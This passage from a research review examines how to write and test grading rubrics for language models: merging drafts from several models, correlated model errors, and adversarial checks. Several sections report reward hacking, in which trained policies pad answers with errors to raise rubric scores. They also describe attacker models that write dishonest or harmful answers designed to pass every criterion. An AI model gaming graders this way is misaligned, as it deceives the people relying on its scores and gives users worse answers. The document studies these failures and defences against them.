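The full system covered 86–89% of the lawyers' criteria on every type of task, so its advantage over a single request depended heavily on how well the single request did. The gain was 20 points for the governance review, 5 for the industry analyses and only 1 for the vendor check. Because there was only one governance task and one vendor task, the difference could be due to either the type of work or those particular documents.

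Karkehabadi and colleagues then combined the single-request and five-route lists for the two tasks with complete results from both. The single-request list covered 82.9% of the lawyers' criteria, the five-route list covered 89.5%, and the combined list covered 93.4%. The 3.9-point gain over the five-route list amounts to about five criteria across the two tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both lists, so this result is no evidence for mixing model families. It does show that a model can miss a requirement with one method and find it with another. But the two methods also shared many omissions. The single request missed 17.1% of the lawyers' criteria and the five routes missed 10.5%. If those misses had been unrelated, both methods would have missed the same 1.8% of the criteria, but the actual figure was 6.6%. Criteria that one method missed were evidently harder for the other too, since the single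 request found 83% of all the criteria but only about 37% of those the five routes had missed. A model from a different family might have found some of the remaining 6.6%, and these tasks would be a good place to test that.

### A good pool and a poor shortlist

The five routes produced pools about five to eight times as long as the lawyers' rubrics. Anyone who wants a rubric of normal length therefore has to discard most of the pool without seeing the lawyers' version.

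Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the criteria by recurrence, on the theory that a requirement is more likely to matter if the pool contains many similar ones. The score of a criterion *c* is

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c'\in \mathcal{N}_5(c)}\cos\big(\phi(c),\phi(c')\big)$$

where *φ* is the embedding that places similar texts close together, and 𝒩<sub>5</sub>(*c*) is the set of the five nearest other criteria in the pool. To find out how much the ranking lost, the researchers also built a shortlist with the lawyers' rubric in view. At each step, this procedure added whichever criterion matched the most requirements not yet covered.

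| Criteria kept | Coverage when ranked by recurrence | Coverage when chosen with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Karkehabadi and colleagues call the difference between the columns the coverage-selection gap. At 60 criteria it is 52.7 points, so most of what the shortlist lacked was already in the pool. The right-hand column isn't a realistic target, since anyone who had the lawyers' rubric wouldn't need to draft another. But the left-hand column is very low. A single request to the same model, with no ranking, covered 78% on average, although its list may have been longer than 60 criteria.

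Ranking by recurrence fails in two ways: it can fill a shortlist with duplicates, and it puts requirements that only one draft included near the bottom. Suppose several models' drafts for the paracetamol question give a pool of twelve lines: five versions of the daily maximum, four of the single dose, two of the interval, and one warning about cold remedies. The versions of the daily maximum have the closest neighbours, so they get the highest scores. A shortlist of four might consist entirely of them and cover only one of the four requirements. The warning has no close neighbour because only one draft included it, so it ranks near the bottom and the shortlist loses a requirement that merging the drafts had added.

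Recurrence is still useful for light pruning. Using it to discard only the lowest-scoring 30% of the pool raised *F*<sub>1</sub> by 6.6 points, presumably because criteria that appear only once are often irrelevant or wrong. Having a language model prune criteria one at a time lowered *F*<sub>1</sub> by 9.8 points, as did having it pick one criterion from each group of similar ones. Both methods removed uncommon criteria that the lawyers had considered necessary.

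Repetition of a point across drafts would be more informative if the system recorded where each instance came from. Four drafts from one model may repeat a point only because that model tends to make it, and models from four developers are somewhat less likely to share that tendency. This system ran the free reading four times, and removing duplicates erased the record of which other routes had found the same requirement. A point the model makes in every free reading could therefore look as well supported as one found by four separate routes.

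Requiring graders to agree can also discard good criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) analyses a rule that keeps a criterion only if all the graders give the same verdict on every answer. If *K* graders each make errors at a rate *ε*, independently of one another, the probability that a criterion survives *M* answers is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^K+\varepsilon^K\big]^M$$

If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, a criterion has a 73% chance of being kept after they grade one answer, but only a 4% chance after ten. The rule discards informative and uninformative criteria at the same rate. *CalibratedRubric* proposes a vote that gives more weight to reliable graders, so that one careless verdict doesn't remove a criterion.

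It would be better to choose each criterion for the shortlist by what it adds to those already chosen. Once the list has the daily maximum, another version of it adds nothing, and the warning about cold remedies becomes the more valuable choice. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest methods of this kind, along with recording each criterion's sources and asking reviewers for brief feedback, but they haven't tested them. Novelty can't be the only test, because a requirement to mention the history of paracetamol would be just as novel as the warning.

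For now, experts should focus on the criteria that only one draft proposed, as they would when merging two experts' lists. A program can group the near-duplicates so the experts have a shorter list to read.

### Merging five drafts from one model

*Rubricon* compared merging with a more selective approach. All its drafts came from one model, GPT-5.1, in five independent calls per question, so it is another test of repetition and not of model families. The researchers measured each rubric's score correlation with an expert-written one, using answers from eight newer or older models. The averages below cover four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical questions:

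| Rubric | Correlation with expert rubric | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| All five drafts merged | 0.402 | 103.2 |
| Selected draft after two rounds of refinement | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Merging raised the correlation on all four benchmarks but made the rubric five times as long, because the researchers left the duplicates in. The refined rubric did better on average than the merged one, with less than a third as many criteria. On the consumer questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.385 for the refined rubric and 0.387 for the merged one.

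Another part of the experiment makes it less likely that the merged rubric's gain came from requirements the selected draft had missed. The first step of refinement searched the four unselected drafts for criteria that the selected one lacked and added about three per question, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.364 to 0.362. If the other drafts had contained important missing requirements, adding them should have raised the correlation.

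More likely, merging averaged out the quirks of individual drafts. One draft may give too much weight to tone and another may word a criterion badly, but these flaws partly cancel out when a score combines all five drafts. This helps grading but doesn't remove a blind spot that all five share. The evidence is inconclusive because the step added only a few criteria and score correlation is poor at detecting a requirement that every answer misses.

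Adding criteria from the other drafts can even make a rubric worse. In one HealthBench question, a user describes a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. The search of the unselected drafts added four criteria, three of which were only prohibitions, such as not inventing a medical history. The correlation for that question fell from 0.613 to 0.420. After the system removed criteria that weak or evasive answers could easily meet, the correlation rose to 0.925. Correlations based on eight answers are noisy, but the example shows why criteria need to be removed as well as added.

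Most of the improvement in the first round came later, when the system wrote answers designed to expose gaps and turned the faults in those answers into new criteria. This raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.395, pruning raised it to 0.408, and a second round raised it to 0.428.

*Rubricon* selects drafts and prunes criteria using example answers instead of recurrence. It takes five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and calculates how much more often the stronger model's answers meet each criterion. The draft with the largest average difference becomes the starting point. Pruning later removes criteria that the weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often, because those probably reward the wrong thing. This measure has a clear advantage over recurrence because a criterion that appears in only one draft can still do well.

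However, the measure misses good criteria that both models' answers fail. If none of the eight answers to the paracetamol question mentions cold remedies, the difference for that warning is zero. Pruning by this measure would leave the criterion in place, but including it lowers a draft's average difference, so the system is slightly more likely to start from a draft that omits the warning.

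## Can a search for wrong answers that pass the rubric find what is missing?

A gap in a rubric is easier to see in a bad answer that gets full marks than in the list of criteria. Training tends to produce such answers anyway, because it reinforces whatever scores well. The result is called reward hacking, in which the score goes up while the real quality of the answers falls or stays the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 questions with rubrics from RubricHub, grading with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two graders. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

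Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly check whether something is present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Criteria of this kind carried about 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Under rubrics like these, adding a paragraph can earn points and rarely loses any, even if half of it is wrong.

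During training, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For disclaimers, the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims but not a higher proportion of them, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

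The paracetamol rubric has the same weakness, since all three of its criteria check only whether a piece of information is present. An answer could give the dose, the interval and the daily maximum, then add eight paragraphs about other painkillers with several errors, and still score 1.

However, the judges who worked without rubrics were told to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims, all of which count against long answers. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The 22.5% weight that HealthBench's own rubrics put on absence criteria can't explain this smaller drop, because the policy never trained on those rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational, and they ran each training set-up only once.

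A better grader solves part of the problem. The overall rating on the medical questions fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker grader also made more mistakes that the policy could exploit. Among criteria the policy had just started to get credit for, the share that all three leading judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

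### An attack, a repair and two checks

Developers who wait for training to expose the gaps pay for a training run and end up with a policy that has learned to use them. Yang and colleagues look for the gaps beforehand. Each round of their procedure, Rubric Armor, has five steps:

1. **Attack.** A model gets the question, the current criteria and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the user, and describes the defect separately.
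2. **Grading.** A grader marks the answer on one criterion at a time. If the answer fails any of them, the attacker can use the marks to revise it.
3. **Judging.** A judge sees the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the criteria or the marks. It decides whether the defect is really there and whether it does substantial harm.
4. **Repair.** A model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones. It can correct a criterion, tighten it or add a new one.
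5. **Review.** The grader marks the same answer against the new rubric. A reviewer then checks that the change is what caught the defect, that the other valid criteria are intact and that correct answers would still pass.

Let *x* be the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* the attacker's answer in round *t*, and *s* the share of criteria that an answer meets. An attack on the current rubric 𝓡<sub>t</sub> succeeds if

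$$s(x,y_t;\mathcal{R}_t)=1\quad\text{and}\quad q_t=1$$

where *q<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the judge confirms the defect. The repaired rubric 𝓡′ replaces the old one if

$$s(x,y_t;\mathcal{R}')<1\quad\text{and}\quad b_t=1$$

where *b<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the reviewer approves the change.

Each formula needs both conditions. A good answer with full marks would count as a successful attack without the judge. The reviewer is needed because the repair step could otherwise add an irrelevant criterion that lowers the score without fixing anything.

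The procedure stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. It stopped early for more than half of the questions.

### One round on the paracetamol rubric

Against the original three-line rubric, an attacker might write this answer for the 50 kg user:

> You can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least 4 hours between doses and no more than eight tablets (4 g) in 24 hours. If you have a cold as well, a hot lemon cold remedy at bedtime will help.

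According to the attacker, the answer is defective because many hot lemon remedies contain paracetamol, so a user who has already taken eight tablets would exceed the safe limit. The attack succeeds because the grader finds all three criteria met, for a score of 3/3, and the judge agrees that the advice is in the answer and could cause an overdose.

Suppose the repair model first adds the criterion "does not recommend a cold remedy". The attacker's answer now scores 3/4, which meets the first condition for accepting the repair. The reviewer should still reject this criterion because it would penalise an answer that recommends a remedy without paracetamol, and would pass an answer that never mentions cold remedies, which leaves the user as uninformed as before.

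On its next attempt, the repair model writes the criterion "tells the user not to take other products that contain paracetamol with the tablets, and gives cold and flu remedies as an example". The attacker's answer fails this too, and so does an answer that leaves the subject out. The reviewer approves the new criterion, so the rubric now covers what it was missing.

The attacker's answer omitted the warning about cold remedies and also recommended one. Yang and colleagues tell the attacker that a missing optional detail isn't a substantial failure, so a judge might not have counted the omission alone as one. Recommending a remedy makes the harm obvious, but the repair may then forbid only that piece of bad advice. Whether the gap closes depends on how broadly the repair model words the new criterion.

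### What the repaired rubrics gained

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair known to be better. A rubric gets full credit for a pair if the better answer scores higher, and half credit for a tie. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini did the grading.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.11% |
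| Repairs based on described defects, with no attack answers | 71.69% |
| Repairs based on answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| ChasingTail, the best rival method | 73.97% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.09% |

In the second row, a model criticises its own rubric, which is the easy alternative most developers would try first. This helped little on average and made the rubrics worse on two of the nine sets. On one of them, a set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.67% to 69.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that criteria based on unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers. The version in the third row also lacked the judge's confirmation, so its lower score isn't due only to the missing adversarial aim.

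The full procedure beat direct drafting on all nine sets. It gained 12 to 13 points on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with 4 on RM-Bench's chat questions and less than 2 on its safety questions. JudgeBench's questions have objectively correct answers, and Yang and colleagues require criteria to include the facts needed for grading, so part of the large gain may come from working out the right answer and writing it into the rubric. That is useful, but it differs from noticing an unstated requirement in an open-ended question.

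There is also reason to doubt that the search found many missing criteria, because the average rubric on JudgeBench grew from 4.36 criteria to only 4.66. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from better criteria, not more of them. The small increase also suggests that most repairs tightened loose criteria or replaced poor ones. The tests didn't compare the repaired rubrics with experts' lists, so the repairs' effect on coverage is unknown.

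The training results come closer to answering that question. Yang and colleagues wrote rubrics for 2,000 everyday questions and trained three small Qwen models on them. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. In the other two, both win rates for Qwen2.5-7B, ChasingTail was slightly ahead, but not when the win rates were adjusted for length and style.

They also tested the trained models on the hardest part of HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 28.9 before training, 32.2 after training with the repaired rubrics and 30.8 with the best competing rubrics. Its completeness score rose from 13.6 to 18.4. Training on better-tested rubrics therefore helped the model meet more of the physicians' requirements, but the lead over the best competing rubrics was only 0.6 to 1.5 points across the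 three models.

The long, error-filled answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found would be harder to prevent this way. In Yang and colleagues' Paris example, the repair adds a check for the wrong continent, but an answer with another false statement about Paris would still pass. There are too many possible errors to cover one at a time, so a rubric also needs a general criterion against false claims and a grader that can recognise them.

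### Questions that the evidence can't answer

Researchers can also use adversarial answers to test rubrics without repairing them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with 169 tasks in which the question calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer explains why no such conclusion is possible. Each task has a certificate, a hidden list of what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence rules out.

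In one task, the user wants a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 20 of its 100 points for stating 0.0% for prevention, reasoning that no trials means no effect. An answer that confidently gave 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

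In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that anything is unusual. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attack answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both that answer and an honest one prepared in advance, and Opus 5 checks the attack answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attack answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

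Eleven models wrote rubrics for the 150 tasks in the main comparison. Attacks exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 hard tasks the rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had picked those tasks because attacks on them had already worked against at least two of three reference models.

For comparison, they tried one generic rubric that rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging. Attacks exploited it on 64% of the hard tasks, and they exploited the tailored rubrics from seven of the eleven models even more often. An attacker may learn exactly which false claim to make from a detailed criterion such as "state the percentage".

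A general request for honesty helped somewhat. When Qin and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

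Whether attacks succeeded also often varied between rubrics for the same task. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks attacks exploited some of the six but not others. Some of that variation is noise in the test, but a developer could reasonably attack several drafts and keep one that the attacks fail to exploit.

These rates describe a determined attacker, and ordinary answers cause less trouble. For 18 of the hard tasks, Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and Qin and colleagues picked the one that scored highest. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the top-scoring answer was never dishonest. On the other five tasks, none of the answers were honest. Training falls between these two tests, since the policy isn't deliberately trying to cheat but has thousands of chances to hit on high-scoring answers.

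### Changing the rubric during training

Two other defences work while the policy is training. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, as two versions of the same Qwen3 model. At every step, the writer produces new rubrics for the policy's latest answers. It earns reward for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, cover varied topics, resemble a reference rubric and help the policy improve. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 20.8, compared with 15.8 after training on fixed reference rubrics.

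Like *Rubricon*'s way of choosing drafts, the reward for spreading scores gives no credit for a criterion that every answer fails. The reference rubric can supply such a criterion only if someone has already included it. Ding and colleagues caution that a writer and a policy built on the same model may amplify each other's biases, and Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating the two together.

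In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach and hide a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Late in training, this raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Dropout slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Dropout doesn't change the rubric's text, so it can't add missing criteria.

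### When the attacker and the judge lack the same fact

Attack and repair can recover a requirement that a model can state but left out of its draft. The cold remedy warning is probably one. A model that omits it when listing criteria may well include it when asked how an answer that meets those criteria could still hurt someone.

The procedure can't find a fact that none of its models has. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one model drafts, attacks, judges, repairs and reviews, and only the grader is a different model. The gaming test by Fu and colleagues had a similar weakness.

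Suppose a manufacturer starts adding paracetamol to a popular throat lozenge after the model's training data ends. Nothing in that data would lead the attacker to recommend the lozenge as a trap. If it mentions the lozenge by chance, it won't describe that as a defect, and the judge rules only on the defect described. So *q<sub>t</sub>* stays at 0 however many rounds the developer runs. The search stops after three failed rounds, as it would for a rubric with nothing missing.

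A shared false belief is worse, because it can damage a correct rubric. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a 50 kg adult should take no more than 750 mg at a time. As the attacker, it writes an answer with the correct dose of up to 1 g and labels it an overdose. It accepts that label when it acts as the judge, then replaces the correct criterion with a wrong one and approves the change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can spread into the rubric.

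**Another model family.** Using a different developer's model for some of the roles is the easiest change to make, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest which role matters most. Starting from Opus 5's rubrics for the 45 hard tasks, they changed first the attacker and then the model that checks answers against the certificate:

| Attacker | Checking model | Rubrics exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 16 of 45 |
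| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 |

Using a new attacker made almost no difference, but using a new checker doubled the count on the same answers. Nobody knows which checker was right. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the 45 honest answers, though these did conflict with their certificates. In attack and repair, a judge that was too strict would add unnecessary criteria to the rubric, and one that was too lenient would leave gaps open.

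All three checkers were given the certificate, so they disagreed only about how to apply the facts. Rubric Armor's judge has no certificate and relies on knowledge from its training. A judge from another family would help there if it had knowledge the attacker's model lacked, but the attacker would still have to propose the defect first. Yang and colleagues tried five models as the drafter, but they changed the model in every role each time, so they didn't test different models in different roles.

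**Machine-checkable facts.** Certificates give a judge facts it would otherwise need to know. When Qin and colleagues turned the certificates into rubrics, attacks exploited none of the 45. That result is partly circular, because the rubric and the checker relied on the same certificate and would both miss any error in it. Certificates also take work. One author inspected and revised all 169 by hand.

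For medicines, a database of ingredients could do part of this job. A program could look up every product named in an answer and flag those that contain paracetamol, including the new lozenge. The attacker could use the same database to find products to recommend as traps, so the search would no longer depend on the model's recall. But the database wouldn't help with a risk it doesn't record, such as dehydration in someone with a low body weight.

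None of these studies used an expert as the judge. The closest was a check in *ImpossibleRubrics*, where one of the researchers rated 40 answers and agreed with the checking model on 38. Those ratings apply only to those 40 answers, so they don't settle the later disagreement between the three checkers.

An expert could still add a lot, because reading a specific bad answer is a good way to notice a missing requirement, as the users of Attune found. The expert should be free to report any fault, whereas Rubric Armor's judge must ignore everything except the alleged defect. A pharmacist who is asked whether an answer gives a safe interval between doses might then point out that it also recommends the wrong lozenge. This wouldn't always work, because the attacker's answers come from a model and may never touch on the subject that the model overlooks.

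Experts don't have to read every answer. In the comparison of checkers, all three models flagged 15 of the 45 attack answers, none flagged 9, and they disagreed on the other 21. Experts would be most useful on those 21. Reading a few of the 9 would also be worthwhile, because any defect that all three models overlooked would have to be among them.

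## What happens when every model lacks the same knowledge?

Merging several models' drafts recovers a missing criterion only if at least one draft includes it, and adversarial testing exposes a gap only if the models running the test have the relevant knowledge. Both methods therefore depend on models making different mistakes. Measurements so far suggest that models make many of the same mistakes, even when competing developers built them, so a source of knowledge from outside the models may be worth more than another model's draft.

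### How often models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even with different developers and architectures.

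The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, and doesn't show how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures the two separately. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Joint failure is the closer parallel for rubrics, because two drafts that both lack the warning about cold remedies leave the same gap whatever else they contain.

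Recent models often fail jointly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

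$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *ρ̄* is their average error correlation. By this measure, the three models are worth 1.4 independent ones.

Choosing models from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered it to 0.07, but judges that guess at random also make unrelated errors, so a low correlation isn't useful by itself. By majority vote, a mixed panel of 11 large and small models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

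*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of events in 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But the combined human forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161). However, the people could follow the news, while the models received only the question and its background.

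Correlations between pairs of models don't measure how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each omit two of four criteria, and each pair has exactly one omission in common, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three pairs share the same omission, all three drafts lack that criterion. If each pair shares a different omission, every criterion appears in at least one draft.

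In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and measures how often every model fails the same problem. All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate was 7.9% on a coding test and 12.7% on science questions that required a written answer. It was lower on multiple-choice versions of the science questions, probably in part because some models guessed correctly. Drafting a rubric is more like writing an answer, since the model isn't given a list of possible criteria to choose from.

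Smaller panels show the same pattern. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

### The baseline objection

Models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each model is wrong on half the questions overall, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 25% of them. If the models' errors are independent within each group, both will actually be wrong on 41%.

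In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing data from the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their statistical model estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The result also depended on which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation rose as they added other developers' models. This happens because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the group lacks a fact, the method rates the question as hard and no longer counts the shared gap as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

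Other features of a test can also create agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that models favour certain answer positions, so one third is too low a baseline for chance agreement among three wrong options. Flawed questions are another possible cause. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their results, using small open models to measure it. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between leading models went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty for small models therefore explains little of the overlap, but some questions may be hard specifically for large models.

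For someone writing a rubric, most of this dispute is about the cause of the problem, not its size. If every model omits a criterion, it is missing whether it is obscure or absent from their training data, and counting such omissions requires no baseline. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because an expert is likely to miss a requirement that everyone finds obscure but may easily supply one that is routine in practice and rarely written down.

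### Three drafts with a common gap

Suppose three models each miss 30% of the criteria that a rubric needs. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose that 20% of the criteria are unknown to every model. Each model's other misses make up 10% of the total, spread over the remaining 80%, so it misses one in eight of the criteria that models can know. The share that all three miss is then

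$$0.2+0.8\times 0.125^3=0.2016$$

or about 20.2%. Adding an expert who also misses 30%, independently of the models, brings this down to 0.2016 × 0.3, or about 6%.

| Drafts merged | Missed by all, unrelated misses | Missed by all, 20% common gap |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 30% | 30% |
| Three models | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Six models | 0.07% | 20.0% |
| Three models and one expert | 0.8% | 6.0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured the size of the common gap for rubrics. With a gap this large, doubling the number of models adds almost none of the missing criteria, while one expert adds most of them. The benefit is smaller if the expert's knowledge resembles the models'. If the expert still misses 30% of criteria overall but misses 60% of those in the common gap, about 12% remain missing instead of 6%.

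A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connects this example with the measured correlations. If two models have error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of items on which both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, any two models both miss 21.25% of the criteria, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. That is close to the 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Grok, so overlap on this scale is plausible. The comparison doesn't confirm the 20% figure, because those models were judging answers, not listing criteria.

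The formula also shows why switching to another model family may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to determine which claims each model treated as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families. If two models each missed 30% of criteria, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%.

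A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Tieman and Markou got a smaller benefit from choosing models for their differences. Groups of five models whose writing had the least structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

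### From wrong answers to missing criteria

Choosing the same wrong answer is only indirect evidence that two models would omit the same criterion, because a model can know a fact and still leave it out of a rubric. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at deciding whether an item belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. When the models reviewed answer keys, they detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The main experiments did not let the models reason before answering. Reasoning closed the gap in tasks with a simple rule for membership, but there is no such rule for which criteria belong in a rubric for an open-ended question.

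Some studies come closer to measuring shared omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts identified in cancer research papers. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different ones that complemented each other. But the models' answers covered most of the key points from three experts combined, so similar lists aren't necessarily poor.

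In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people and models searched the same set of publications for those that belonged in a literature review. Only seven of the 316 eligible publications were found by just one of the nine workflows, and in all seven cases it was a human workflow.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) is the most detailed study of shared omissions, and it traced them to a cause other than missing knowledge. Gun had four open models check 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models agreed that many reports contained no such limit, but stronger models that read a sample of the reports in full found limits that all four had missed. Gun estimates that all four missed about one in eight of the reports that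 contained a limit.

All 16 sampled misses were caused by rules common to all four models, such as software that had not selected the right passage or a prompt that had not asked for that kind of clause. No model had overlooked a clause it had been given and told to record. Disagreement between the models was almost no help in detecting such misses. When Gun also counted limits in contracts attached to the reports, the share of reports that each model flagged rose by about three percentage points, but disagreement between models changed by at most 0.3 points.

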